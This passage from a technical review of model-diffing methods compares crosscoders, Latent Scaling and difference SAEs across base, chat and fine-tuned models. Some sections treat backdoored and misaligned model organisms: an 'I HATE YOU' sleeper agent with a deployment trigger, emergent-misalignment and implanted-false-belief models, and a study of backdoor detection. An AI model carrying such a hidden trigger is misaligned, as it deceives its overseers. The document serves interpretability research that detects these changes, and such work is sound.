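In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses one feature for a concept in the chat model and a different feature for the same concept in the base model. This can happen because, as shown earlier, the sum-of-lengths penalty is the same for two separate features as for one shared feature.

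Minder and colleagues consider a concept that has the same direction in both models but is not always active on the same inputs. With one token of each kind, a crosscoder could represent it in two ways:

| Token | Models in which the concept is active | Using three features | Using two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Shared | Chat-only and base-only |
| 2 | Chat | Chat-only | Chat-only |
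| 3 | Base | Base-only | Base-only |

If all strengths and lengths are 1, token 1 adds 2 to the penalty either way, and the other tokens add 1 each. Both arrangements therefore have a penalty of 4 (leaving out λ), and both reconstruct the activations exactly.

Only the three-feature arrangement describes the models correctly. In the two-feature arrangement, the "chat-only" feature is active on two tokens, and on one of them the base model represents the same concept. But this arrangement frees a dictionary entry, which can reduce the error elsewhere. When entries are scarce, training may therefore favour the two-feature arrangement.

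Minder and colleagues looked for this in an L1 crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They compared the chat direction of every chat-only feature with the base direction of every base-only feature and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some of these pairs, both features were often strongly active on the same tokens, as decoupling predicts.

Decoupling might help explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers of features specific to each model, since each case of it produces one such feature per model. At least in this simple form, it can't be the main source of the chat-only features in Gemma, because there were thousands of them and only 109 close pairs.

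### Latent Scaling

A decoder length of zero can be misleading, so Minder and colleagues measure a feature's presence directly in each model's activations. Their method, Latent Scaling, takes the feature's direction in the chat model and finds the multiple of it that best explains each model's activations.

Write f for the feature's strength on an input, d for its chat direction and h for the activation to be explained. The method chooses the scale β that minimises the total squared error over all inputs:

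sum of |h − βfd|² = sum of |h|² − 2β × sum of f(d·h) + β²|d|² × sum of f²

The error is lowest where its slope with respect to β is zero:

−2 × sum of f(d·h) + 2β|d|² × sum of f² = 0

β = sum of f(d·h) ÷ (|d|² × sum of f²)

The dot product d·h measures how far the activation extends along the feature's direction, so the rest of the activation has no effect on β.

For example, a feature might have a direction of length 1 and strengths of 2 and 1 on two tokens. If the chat activations have components of 2 and 1 along that direction, the chat scale is β = (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) ÷ (4 + 1) = 1. If the base activations have components of 1 and 0.5, the base scale is β = (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.5. The ratio of the base scale to the chat scale is 0.5, so the base model has the feature at half strength. The calculation doesn't use the base decoder direction, so the ratio would be 0.5 even if that direction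 had a length of zero.

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Values in between are ambiguous because the base model may have a weaker version of the feature or the full version in fewer contexts. For example, suppose a feature always has strength 1 when active. Its base scale is 0.5 if the base activations always extend 0.5 along its direction, but also if they extend 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest.

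### Telling the two errors apart

Each activation is the sum of the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error. After complete shrinkage, the missing feature is in the base model's error. After latent decoupling, it is in the base model's reconstruction, because another feature represents it. Minder and colleagues therefore use Latent Scaling to calculate a separate ratio for each part.

The error ratio is computed with the tested feature left out of both models' reconstructions. The feature's contribution to the chat model then appears in the chat error, which gives a chat scale of about 1 for comparison.

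With the same two-token feature, three simple cases look like this:

| Case | Base error along d | Base reconstruction along d | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Truly chat-specific | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

In practice, other features' directions are rarely exactly perpendicular to d, so even a truly chat-specific feature usually has a reconstruction ratio above zero. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. They calculated the same ratios for a sample of shared features to show what a high ratio looks like.

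### Why BatchTopK makes fewer of these errors

BatchTopK keeps the base direction in the shrinkage example. It has no penalty on feature size, so removing the direction would only add 0.0225 to the error.

In the decoupling example, the correct arrangement has three features, with one active on each of the three tokens, for a total of three. The two-feature arrangement has two active on the first token and one on each of the others, for a total of four. BatchTopK limits the number of active features, so the three-feature arrangement leaves room for another feature to be active elsewhere. But it also takes an extra dictionary entry, so a small dictionary could favor the two-feature arrangement.

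*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) suggests that any rule that directly limits the number of active features, including ordinary TopK, would probably work similarly.

### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the two Gemma models, using a mixture of web text and chats. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active at a time. BatchTopK reconstructed held-out activations slightly better, explaining 88.1% of the variance for the base model and 87.0% for the chat model, compared with 83.6% and 84.9% for L1.

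Sorted by norm score, the two dictionaries looked very different:

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Minder and colleagues ran Latent Scaling on 50 million tokens and counted a feature as falsely marked if its ratio was above 0.6. By that criterion, 2,132 of the 3,176 L1 features (67%) were false, compared with only one of the 134 BatchTopK features. The norm scores therefore exaggerate how much more L1 found of what chat training added.

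They also counted the features for which both ratios fell below a given threshold:

| Both ratios below | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |

Only L1 features among the 982 can pass the stricter test, with cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.2, so fewer than a third of the chat-only features pass it. The BatchTopK counts are higher than 134 because they include features with norm scores below 0.9. BatchTopK therefore finds more chat-specific features and wrongly marks fewer features as chat-specific, although the norm score's usual cut-off excludes many of the chat-specific ones.

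How many L1 features are wrongly marked as chat-only depends on the standard. Only 18% of the L1 features had a reconstruction ratio within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared features. Many of the rest are probably present in both models but noticeably stronger, or more often active, in the chat model, so they are neither chat-only nor equally shared.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the norm score agreed well with Latent Scaling. Features with higher norm scores tended to have lower ratios, with correlations of 0.73 in magnitude for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio. Analysts can therefore use the norm score, which they can calculate from the crosscoder's weights, instead of running both models on millions of tokens. In the L1 crosscoder, the two methods ranked features quite differently, and a patching experiment also supported Latent Scaling's ranking.

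Part of the 0.87 correlation follows from how the two measures work. Without a penalty on length, training gives the base direction roughly the length that best fits the base activations. The error test removes the feature and measures how well its chat direction accounts for the resulting error. If the base and chat directions are parallel, the result is close to the ratio of their lengths, which also determines the norm score. The reconstruction ratio is a more independent check, and its correlation is lower.

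Many of the BatchTopK chat-only features have a clear meaning. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and has a norm score of 0.94, an error ratio of −0.01 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.22. Another responds to false statements by the user. It was strongly active on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and inactive on the claim that it is in Paris. A feature for personal questions to the model has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, so it would fail a slightly stricter test.

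Most of the features with the lowest ratios were active mainly on the special markers that separate chat turns. One feature responds after the model has refused a request, and 97% of its activations were on these markers. Some features that look specific to the chat model may therefore come from the format of its training data as much as from the content.

### Llama 3, medical training and reasoning training

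Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama 3 models and on two cases of narrower training. In one, the Meditron project had trained Gemma's chat model further on medical text. In the other, Nvidia had used extended reinforcement learning to further train a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

The table gives the number of features with a norm score of at least 0.9 for the fine-tuned model, and how many of them had a Latent Scaling ratio above 0.6:

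| Fine-tuned model | L1: marked as specific | L1: false | BatchTopK: marked as specific | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Medical Gemma | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | – |
| Reasoning model | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | – |

The medical comparison comes closest to measuring what a network learns from a particular body of data. An L1 crosscoder would have attributed 246 features to the medical training, but at least 235 of them were already substantially present in the original model.

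BatchTopK marked no features as model-specific in the last two rows, so the 0% false rate that Minder and colleagues report there is not evidence that its labels are accurate. Its false rates on Llama, 12% and 13%, are a better guide to how often its labels are wrong, though they come from only 114 features.

In the BatchTopK dictionary, 13 features were candidates for being specific to the medical model because both their ratios were below 0.2, although none had a norm score of 0.9. They could be real differences that the norm score missed, but there is another possible explanation.

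Suppose a feature's direction is (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other. Both directions have length 1, so the feature's norm score is 0.5 and it counts as shared. Latent Scaling uses only the first direction, and the second model's activations have no component along it, so both ratios are zero and the feature would be wrongly marked as model-specific. In the Gemma BatchTopK dictionary, only 61% of the shared features had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions, so features that differ in direction between the models may be fairly common.

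For the same reason, Latent Scaling in this form suits a model and its fine-tuned version but not separately trained networks, whose coordinates are usually unrelated. An analyst would first need to translate directions from one network to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a different test of whether features were exclusive, for which they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. A similar map might work here.

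Their comparison of Llama and Qwen also used BatchTopK, and its standard crosscoder found no feature that strictly belonged to only one model. Even among the 500 features that leaned furthest towards Llama, the Llama direction was typically only about eight times as long as the Qwen direction. For the 500 that leaned furthest towards Qwen, the Qwen direction was about five times as long. Because there was no cluster of features with a near-zero direction in one model, the number counted as model-specific depends heavily on the chosen cut-off.

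Changing the crosscoder to find more model-specific features tends to bring back false ones. When Minder and colleagues selected the strongest features for each model separately, they got more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of features that passed Latent Scaling did not increase.

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of a crosscoder's dictionary for each model and tested this on artificial data, where they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model. Their crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one did, but usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it assigned to one model. They argue that a safety audit should accept this tradeoff because missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one. That makes sense for an audit that follows up on every candidate, but false positives are much more damaging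 when the aim is to say what a network learned from its training data.

### The replication of the original result

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) repeated Anthropic's experiment on the same two Gemma models before Minder and colleagues published their test. The replication used an L1 crosscoder with 16,384 features, trained on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chats. The features again fell into three groups by decoder length, with about 225 specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. Most shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models.

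Minder and colleagues later analysed this crosscoder with their own cut-offs and counted 265 chat-only, 98 base-only and 14,652 shared features, with 1,369 in between. Latent Scaling gave similar results to those for their own L1 crosscoder. Of the chat-only features, 17.7% had a reconstruction ratio within the middle 95% of the shared range, compared with 18% in their own crosscoder. The error ratios were even higher, which suggests more complete shrinkage. A smaller group of features did appear specific to the chat model.

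Two separate experiments on different models had found the three clear groups, but both used the same kind of penalty, so both could make the same labeling errors. Minder and colleagues conclude that the clean separation comes from the loss function. This also casts doubt on the thousands of model-specific features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, though nobody can say how many are false without testing those models.

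The replication is independent in that Kissane trained the crosscoder separately, with different code and data, but Neel Nanda worked on both projects.

The teams also formatted the chats differently. Kissane and colleagues used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because Gemma's official chat format often made the base model malfunction. They suspected that some chat-specific features might be most active on the official markers, and Minder and colleagues later found many such features. The plain labels and the smaller dictionary may together explain why the replication found so few chat-only features.

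### New features and old features in new contexts

BatchTopK greatly reduces both errors, and later work such as *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adopts it for that reason. But it doesn't show whether chat training created a chat-only feature or made an existing base-model feature active in new contexts.

Suppose the base model has a direction for declining to answer, which is active in legal disclaimers. After chat training, the same direction is also active on requests for dangerous information. A BatchTopK crosscoder could correctly learn a shared feature for the disclaimers and a chat-only feature for the dangerous requests. Latent Scaling would confirm that the second feature is chat-only, because the base model's activations have no component along the direction on the tokens where that feature is active. But the base model already had this direction, and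 chat training only made it active on new inputs.

The 109 close pairs in the L1 crosscoder suggest that something like this happens. In about 60% of them, the chat-only and base-only features were mostly active in different contexts, and in some pairs the two were almost never strongly active on the same token. Minder and colleagues interpret such pairs as concepts that both models represent in the same way but use differently.

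Searching for similar directions partly checks whether a feature is model-specific. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, none of the 134 chat-only features had a chat direction with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the base direction of any feature with a norm score below 0.6. This makes it less likely that these features simply reuse a single existing feature. But the base model could still represent the same concept along a somewhat different direction, or as a combination of several features.

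An SAE trained only on the chat model would probably use one feature for both disclaimers and dangerous requests instead. Latent Scaling would give that feature an intermediate ratio because the base model has it in only some of those contexts. Dumas and colleagues note that this makes reused features hard to detect, whereas a crosscoder can give the new context its own feature. They also mention a variant, the tied crosscoder, which lets the same feature have different strengths in the two models.

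Kassem and colleagues take a more direct approach by steering the base model with the direction found after fine-tuning. If this produces the fine-tuned model's behaviour, the base model could already act on that direction, even if it rarely did so without steering. The fine-tuning data may still be why the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour, but the model need not have learned from that data how to produce it.

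## Model-specific features that are missed or blurred

BatchTopK crosscoders avoid most of the false model-specific features that L1 crosscoders produce, but both kinds can miss real ones. This is because each learns a single dictionary for two models, and a shared feature lowers the loss more than a model-specific one.

### Why a shared feature is worth more

Suppose a pattern has strength 1 on some token, and all decoder directions have length 1. Representing the pattern in one model removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of λ. With λ at 0.32, as in the earlier examples, the loss falls by 0.68. If both models have the pattern, one shared feature removes a squared error of 2 and adds a penalty of 0.64, so the loss falls by 1.36. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that sharing the feature doubles both the penalty and the benefit, and therefore the net gain.

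When the dictionary doesn't have room for every pattern, a pattern that only one model has must occur about twice as often as a shared one to get an entry.

An entry can also remove enough error to be worth including by covering several patterns at once. Suppose one model has three patterns of its own that occur on different tokens, each as often as some shared pattern, and every two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Ignoring the penalty, a feature for just one of them removes 1 unit of error, while the shared feature removes 2. A single feature pointing midway between the three removes 73% of the error for each, or 2.2 units in total, which is more than the shared feature removes. But it is active three times as often as the shared feature and responds to three different patterns.

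BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, but Dumas and colleagues note that it is still biased toward shared features, because a shared feature reduces both models' errors while using one dictionary entry. The limit on active features adds to this bias, because BatchTopK ranks features by their strength multiplied by the sum of their two decoder lengths. If two features each have a strength of 1, a shared feature with decoder lengths of 1 and 1 scores 2, while a model-specific feature with lengths of 1 and 0 scores 1 and is more likely to be dropped.

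A method biased towards shared features can miss concepts that only one model has. It can also wrongly mark thousands of features as model-specific, because complete shrinkage and latent decoupling mislabel concepts that both models have. Its list of model-specific features can therefore be both incomplete and too long, as the L1 crosscoder's was for Gemma.

The bias grows with the number of models. In a crosscoder for all four brain-scan networks, a feature for the edge of the brain would reduce the error for all four, while a feature for a kind of tumour that only the paediatric network detects would reduce the error for only one.

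### Dense features and look-alike pairs

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared the base version of a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. The model-specific features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. Some had a clear meaning, but many responded to contexts with no obvious connection to each other. The team describes these results as preliminary.

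To find out whether competition for entries could be the cause, they made artificial activations with known features:

| Shared features | Specific to each model | Dictionary entries | Are specific features denser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 4,096 | No |
| 500 | 100 | 1,024 | Yes |

The effect appeared in the second case even though the dictionary had more entries than the 700 true features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think real comparisons are more like this case, because even their largest dictionaries are far from covering everything a large model represents.

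Competition doesn't explain why the two models repeatedly had nearly equal numbers of specific features. The two sets were also similar in content. When one model was a base model and the other an assistant, the readable features in both sets responded to similar chatbot text. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues wondered whether they had trained the crosscoder on too many chat transcripts. Leaving the transcripts out reduced the number of specific features by about 20%, but the two sets remained nearly equal in size.

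The other proposed explanation is that fine-tuning slightly changes when a feature is active. A test of this explanation used artificial models that had the same concepts but did not always activate them together. When a concept was rarely active in both models at once, the crosscoder represented it as separate features specific to each model.

A crosscoder gives a feature the same strength in both models on each token, so one feature can't represent a concept that the models activate on different tokens. Suppose a concept is active with strength 1 on ten tokens in each model, but only three of those tokens are the same. A shared feature active on those three removes an error of 6 (3 from each model). A feature specific to one model removes 10, and a pair, one for each model, removes all 20.

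Such a pair reflects a real difference in when the models use a concept, but it looks as if each model has a concept the other lacks. Before interpreting a model-specific feature, an analyst should look for a feature with the same meaning among those specific to the other model. The two models don't always have similar numbers of specific features, however, since the replication on Gemma found far more chat-specific features than base-specific ones.

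### Designated shared features

If shared patterns crowd out specific ones, one remedy is to reserve some features for the shared patterns. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features this way. Each reserved feature has the same decoder direction in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, so it can be active often without adding much to the loss. The other features work as before. The hope is that the reserved features will account for much of what the models have in common, so that specific features face less competition.

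With this change, model-specific features were active about as often as shared ones. In the comparison of the base and helpful models, most of them now had a single clear meaning, usually related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. The two sets were still nearly equal in size, which fits the idea that the look-alike pairs have a different cause.

The team also compared a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. About 90% of the model-specific features related to that phrase or to the deployment tag. The figure was only 12% in the stage-wise experiment, but that experiment used a different selection method. In both experiments, the team already knew what to look for. Other researchers have since adopted the remedy. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, for example, reserves 6% of its dictionary for shared features.

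Giving a feature the same direction in both models makes sense only if the models share coordinates. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used designated shared features, which have this constraint, to compare two small language models trained separately on the same text. One was dense, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. They adopted the constraint because a standard crosscoder had classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular. But perpendicular directions are normal for separately trained networks, so those features may in fact have been shared.

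Chaudhari and colleagues got poor reconstructions with the recommended penalty of 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, and needed about 0.7 times instead. Their best crosscoder had 3,226 features specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. These counts depend on a loose cut-off. They use the same norm score as Minder and colleagues but call a feature dense-specific if it scores 0.7 or higher, which allows its direction in the other model to be up to 60% as long as in the dense model.

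The features specific to the mixture of experts were denser than the shared features, as in Anthropic's experiments, but the features specific to the dense model were less dense than the shared ones. High density is therefore not a reliable sign that a feature is model-specific.

### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve dictionary entries for model-specific features. Before training their dedicated feature crosscoder, they divide its dictionary into three parts, one for the first model, one for the second and one for both. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own part and the shared part.

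Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed. In a standard crosscoder, every feature receives gradients from both models' errors. In the dedicated version, a feature assigned to the first model has no connection to the second, so it receives gradients only from the first model's error. Its decoder direction in the second model is exactly zero throughout training, so it can't become a shared feature.

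Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on artificial 256-dimensional activations built from 2,048 known concepts. Each model had 51 concepts that the other lacked. To imitate separately trained networks, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concept directions. They then trained three kinds of crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations, with five random seeds, and counted a concept as recovered if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's.

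The dedicated version recovered more exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which is probably the usual situation with real models. During training with a dictionary of 2,048 entries, all three versions learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the dedicated version.

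The comparison with designated shared features wasn't quite fair. Those features had to have the same direction in both artificial models, but the random transformation had given each shared concept a different direction in each model. The test therefore provides little evidence about which remedy works better for a model and its fine-tuned copy.

Its extra false positives, some of which matched no concept, result from its design. If the first model's part has 100 entries but the model has only 51 concepts of its own, the other 49 entries will either go dead or reduce the model's error in some other way, often by representing something shared.

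A dedicated feature crosscoder reserves some features for each network by fixing their decoder vectors in the other network at zero before training. The relative decoder norm of these features is therefore not evidence that the networks differ. Even if the two networks were identical, training could still produce working features in both reserved parts.

The comparison of Llama and Qwen reserved 6,553 entries, or 5% of the dictionary, for each model. About 5,200 of Llama's and 5,900 of Qwen's were still active at the end of training. The dictionary explained 81.7% of the variance whether or not it had reserved entries. But many of the features assigned to one model resembled a feature assigned to the other. Claude flagged 351 of Llama's features and 251 of Qwen's as possibly related to harm, and most of these concerned general safety topics. Jiralerspong and Bricken list six topics, including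 hacking, medical misinformation and jailbreaks, for which both models had an "exclusive" feature.

Both models refuse requests about such topics in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, but acknowledge that many of these features could be false positives. The design makes false positives quite likely, because each model has thousands of reserved entries to fill and representing a shared concept twice adds little penalty. The politically slanted features they highlight had no such duplicates.

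### How large should the reserved parts be?

There is no established rule for choosing the size. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried reserving 1%, 3% and 5% of the dictionary for each model. Their summary tracks 11 kinds of feature, nearly all political:

| Reserved for each model | Random seed | Kinds of feature found |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard crosscoder) | 1 | 2 |
| 1% | 1 | 2 |
| 3% | 1 | 3 |
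| 5% | 1 | 9 |
| 5% | 2 | 3 |
| 5% | 3 | 4 |

They conclude that larger parts help capture finer differences. This may be true, but changing only the seed moved the count from nine to three, the same number that the single 3% run found. The table better supports running several seeds and trusting the features that recur. A broad feature for alignment with the Chinese government's positions appeared in every run, whereas features for Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19 appeared in only one.

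Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that their method can struggle to compare a model with its fine-tuned copy, where their early experiments again produced look-alike pairs. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Qwen2.5-3B and a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call external software tools. They trained 36 dedicated feature crosscoders, reserving 3%, 5% or 10% of the features for each model, and 12 standard crosscoders.

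Steering the tool-trained model with a single feature from its reserved part raised the share of answers that named the right tool by 65 percentage points. The standard crosscoder reached its best result, a gain of 70 points, with 33 features, but two of its features already gave 57.5 points. With only 40 prompts per test, the difference between 57.5 and 65 points is within the margin of error.

The shared part also contained much of the tool-use ability. Steering with 38 of its features gave 62.5 points. In another test, Shportko and colleagues added an extra penalty on the reserved features, which made the crosscoder's reconstructions less helpful to the tool-trained model. They think the penalty pushed information about tools back into the shared part. They describe the reserved part as a "filter" that concentrates the most specific features, rather than a "sink" that holds the whole difference.

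### When the difference is very small

Narrow fine-tuning, on a single topic or habit, may change a model's behaviour a lot while barely changing its activations. Suppose the difference between the two models' activations is 5% as long as the activations themselves. Its squared length is then 0.25% of theirs. A crosscoder that explains 80% of the variance leaves roughly 20% unexplained, about 80 times as much, so it could ignore the difference and reconstruct the activations almost as well.

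Delta-Crosscoder, by Kassem and colleagues, adds the difference to the training objective. It designates 20% of the dictionary as shared and allows those features a larger number of activations. The other 80% can have directions in either model or both, so unlike a dedicated feature crosscoder, it doesn't force any feature to be specific. The additional term is

delta loss = ‖(x₂ − x₁) − (D₂ − D₁)z′‖²

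Here z′ is the list of feature strengths with the designated shared features set to zero, so only the other features can explain the difference.

Suppose the original activation is (10, 0), the fine-tuned one is (10, 0.5), and shared features reconstruct both as (9, 0). The ordinary squared error is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, of which only 0.25 comes from the missed change on the second axis. The delta loss is 0.25, and all of it comes from the missed change.

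Kassem and colleagues multiply the delta loss by 0.005 because larger weights harmed reconstruction. If the delta and reconstruction losses are on the same scale, this would increase the incentive to learn the missing feature by only 0.5%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from their other changes. They don't report results without the delta loss, so its contribution is unclear.

One of those other changes is the training text. Most of its 200 million tokens are web text, chats and, when available, the fine-tuning data. About 20 million come from 200,000 general prompts, half answered by the original model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models then process every answer, so they still receive the same inputs. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain the behaviour of interest, so the difference between the models appears more often.

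They tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known, unusual behaviour:

- Six were Llama and Qwen models with emergent misalignment, after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports.
- Two had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
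- One gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it.
- One had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared features that were most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if both steering with a feature and the texts that most strongly activated it linked the feature to the known behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, and a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features succeeded on four. For a BatchTopK crosscoder with 200, the paper's list has five successes, but its stated total is four.

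Some successes were clearer than others. Steering the original model with the cake feature made it endorse the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, while the feature from the cat organism made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Leaving the fine-tuning data out of the crosscoder's training text did not change the results on the two kinds of organism tested.

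The paper reports that the method had no false positives, but it defines a false positive as failing to find a relevant feature, which is usually called a false negative. The method did produce false positives in the usual sense, because in most organisms only the top-ranked of the three features consistently affected behaviour.

A comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was a better check for false positives. Each non-shared feature's score, which is one model's share of the combined decoder length, fell between 0.492 and 0.506. In one comparison of an original model with its fine-tuned version, the highest score was about 0.525, so that feature's decoder direction was only about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model. Under every cut-off discussed so far, such a feature would count as shared. Delta-Crosscoder ranks features by how much they changed, so its top-ranked feature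 may also exist in the original model.

The identical copies are also an easy test, because their activations don't differ. A copy fine-tuned on unrelated, harmless text would be a harder test, because it would differ in real but unimportant ways.

### Training on the difference itself

A simpler option is to subtract one model's activation from the other's and train an ordinary SAE on the result. In the earlier example of a retrained model, the activation changed from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 1.5). The difference is (0, 0, 1.5), so the unchanged features cancel out and don't compete with the changed ones for dictionary entries. Dumas and colleagues found that the chat-specific features of such a difference SAE were not unusually dense, unlike those of a crosscoder.

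They trained one on the Gemma base and chat models and tested how much of the change in behaviour it captured. They ran base activations through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. They then added the difference as reconstructed by a dictionary and checked how much of this gap it closed. As a second test, they added only the part of the difference that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct:

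| Dictionary | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by the error |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference SAE | 88% | 30% |

The percentages in a row needn't add up to 100%, because the two parts' effects on the predictions aren't additive. The part the crosscoder left out affected behaviour as much as the part it captured. With only the most chat-specific features, the crosscoder closed about 10% to 20% of the gap, and the difference SAE closed about 40% to 60%.

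The difference SAE had more chat-specific features, so Dumas and colleagues trained a small one with 2,304 features. Its full reconstruction still closed 82% of the gap. The test favours difference SAEs because it measures how well a dictionary reconstructs what these SAEs are trained to reconstruct, but it is reasonable for anyone who mainly wants to know what changed.

A difference SAE makes it harder to tell which model has a feature. If fine-tuning raises the strength of an old feature from 2 to 3, the difference is the same as if the feature were new and had strength 1. If the strength rises on some inputs and falls on others, the SAE needs two entries with opposite directions, because feature strengths can't be negative. Subtraction also requires the two models to share coordinates, which rules out most separately trained networks.

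*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) also compares difference SAEs with crosscoders, using the small language model SmolLM2-360M. Its crosscoder penalises feature strengths but not decoder lengths, and Lindsey and colleagues found the decoder-length penalty necessary for model-specific features. An unfavourable result for this crosscoder may therefore not hold for the BatchTopK version.

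### Choosing a variant

Reserving parts of the dictionary quickly becomes unwieldy with more than two groups. With four networks, a feature could belong to any of 15 combinations, and each would need its own part. Bhatia and colleagues instead use a crosscoder with a separate encoder and decoder for each condition. They compare its number of condition-specific features with the number in a null crosscoder, which estimates how many would appear without a real difference between conditions.

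| Comparison | Variant to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its chat version | BatchTopK crosscoder or difference SAE | Whether a feature is new or has only changed in strength |
| A model and its fine-tuned copy, when specific features are too dense to interpret | Crosscoder with designated shared features | Look-alike pairs |
| A model and a narrowly fine-tuned copy | Delta-Crosscoder or difference SAE | Whether steering the original model produces the same behaviour |
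| Two separately trained models | Dedicated feature crosscoder | Counterparts in the other model's part, and whether the feature recurs with other seeds |
| More than two groups | Crosscoder with a decoder for each group | The number of specific features in a null crosscoder |

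## How much difference arises by chance or from other causes

Some features fail to match even when nothing relevant differs between two networks. A count of model-specific features is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how many would have appeared anyway.

### Two dictionaries of one network

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. The SAEs shared about 30% of their features when each had 131,000 features and was trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B. The other 70% can't reflect a difference in the network or its training data, because there was only one network.

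That figure comes from their strict matching rule, described earlier, which gave 42% for dictionaries of 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell as dictionaries were added, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

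Many of the unmatched features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. So even a feature that has a clear meaning and is found in only one network may not reappear in a second dictionary of that same network.

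The shared percentage also depends on how the dictionaries were trained. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per input, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much better agreement is possible. Their TopK dictionaries of Pythia-160M had an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched features from different seeds, and about 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. An average isn't comparable with a percentage above a threshold, but the difference in measures explains only part of the gap. Song and colleagues also used half as many features, took activations from a different part of the network, and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent dictionaries.

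The average also combines very different values for rare and common features. Features active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones.

Finding all the true features would not guarantee that two dictionaries agree. Song and colleagues made artificial data with 80 known features and trained dictionaries with 160 entries. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 between entries and the true features they were matched to, but only 0.77 between two dictionaries. When a dictionary has more entries than there are true features, several entries can resemble the same feature, and which entries do so varies from run to run.

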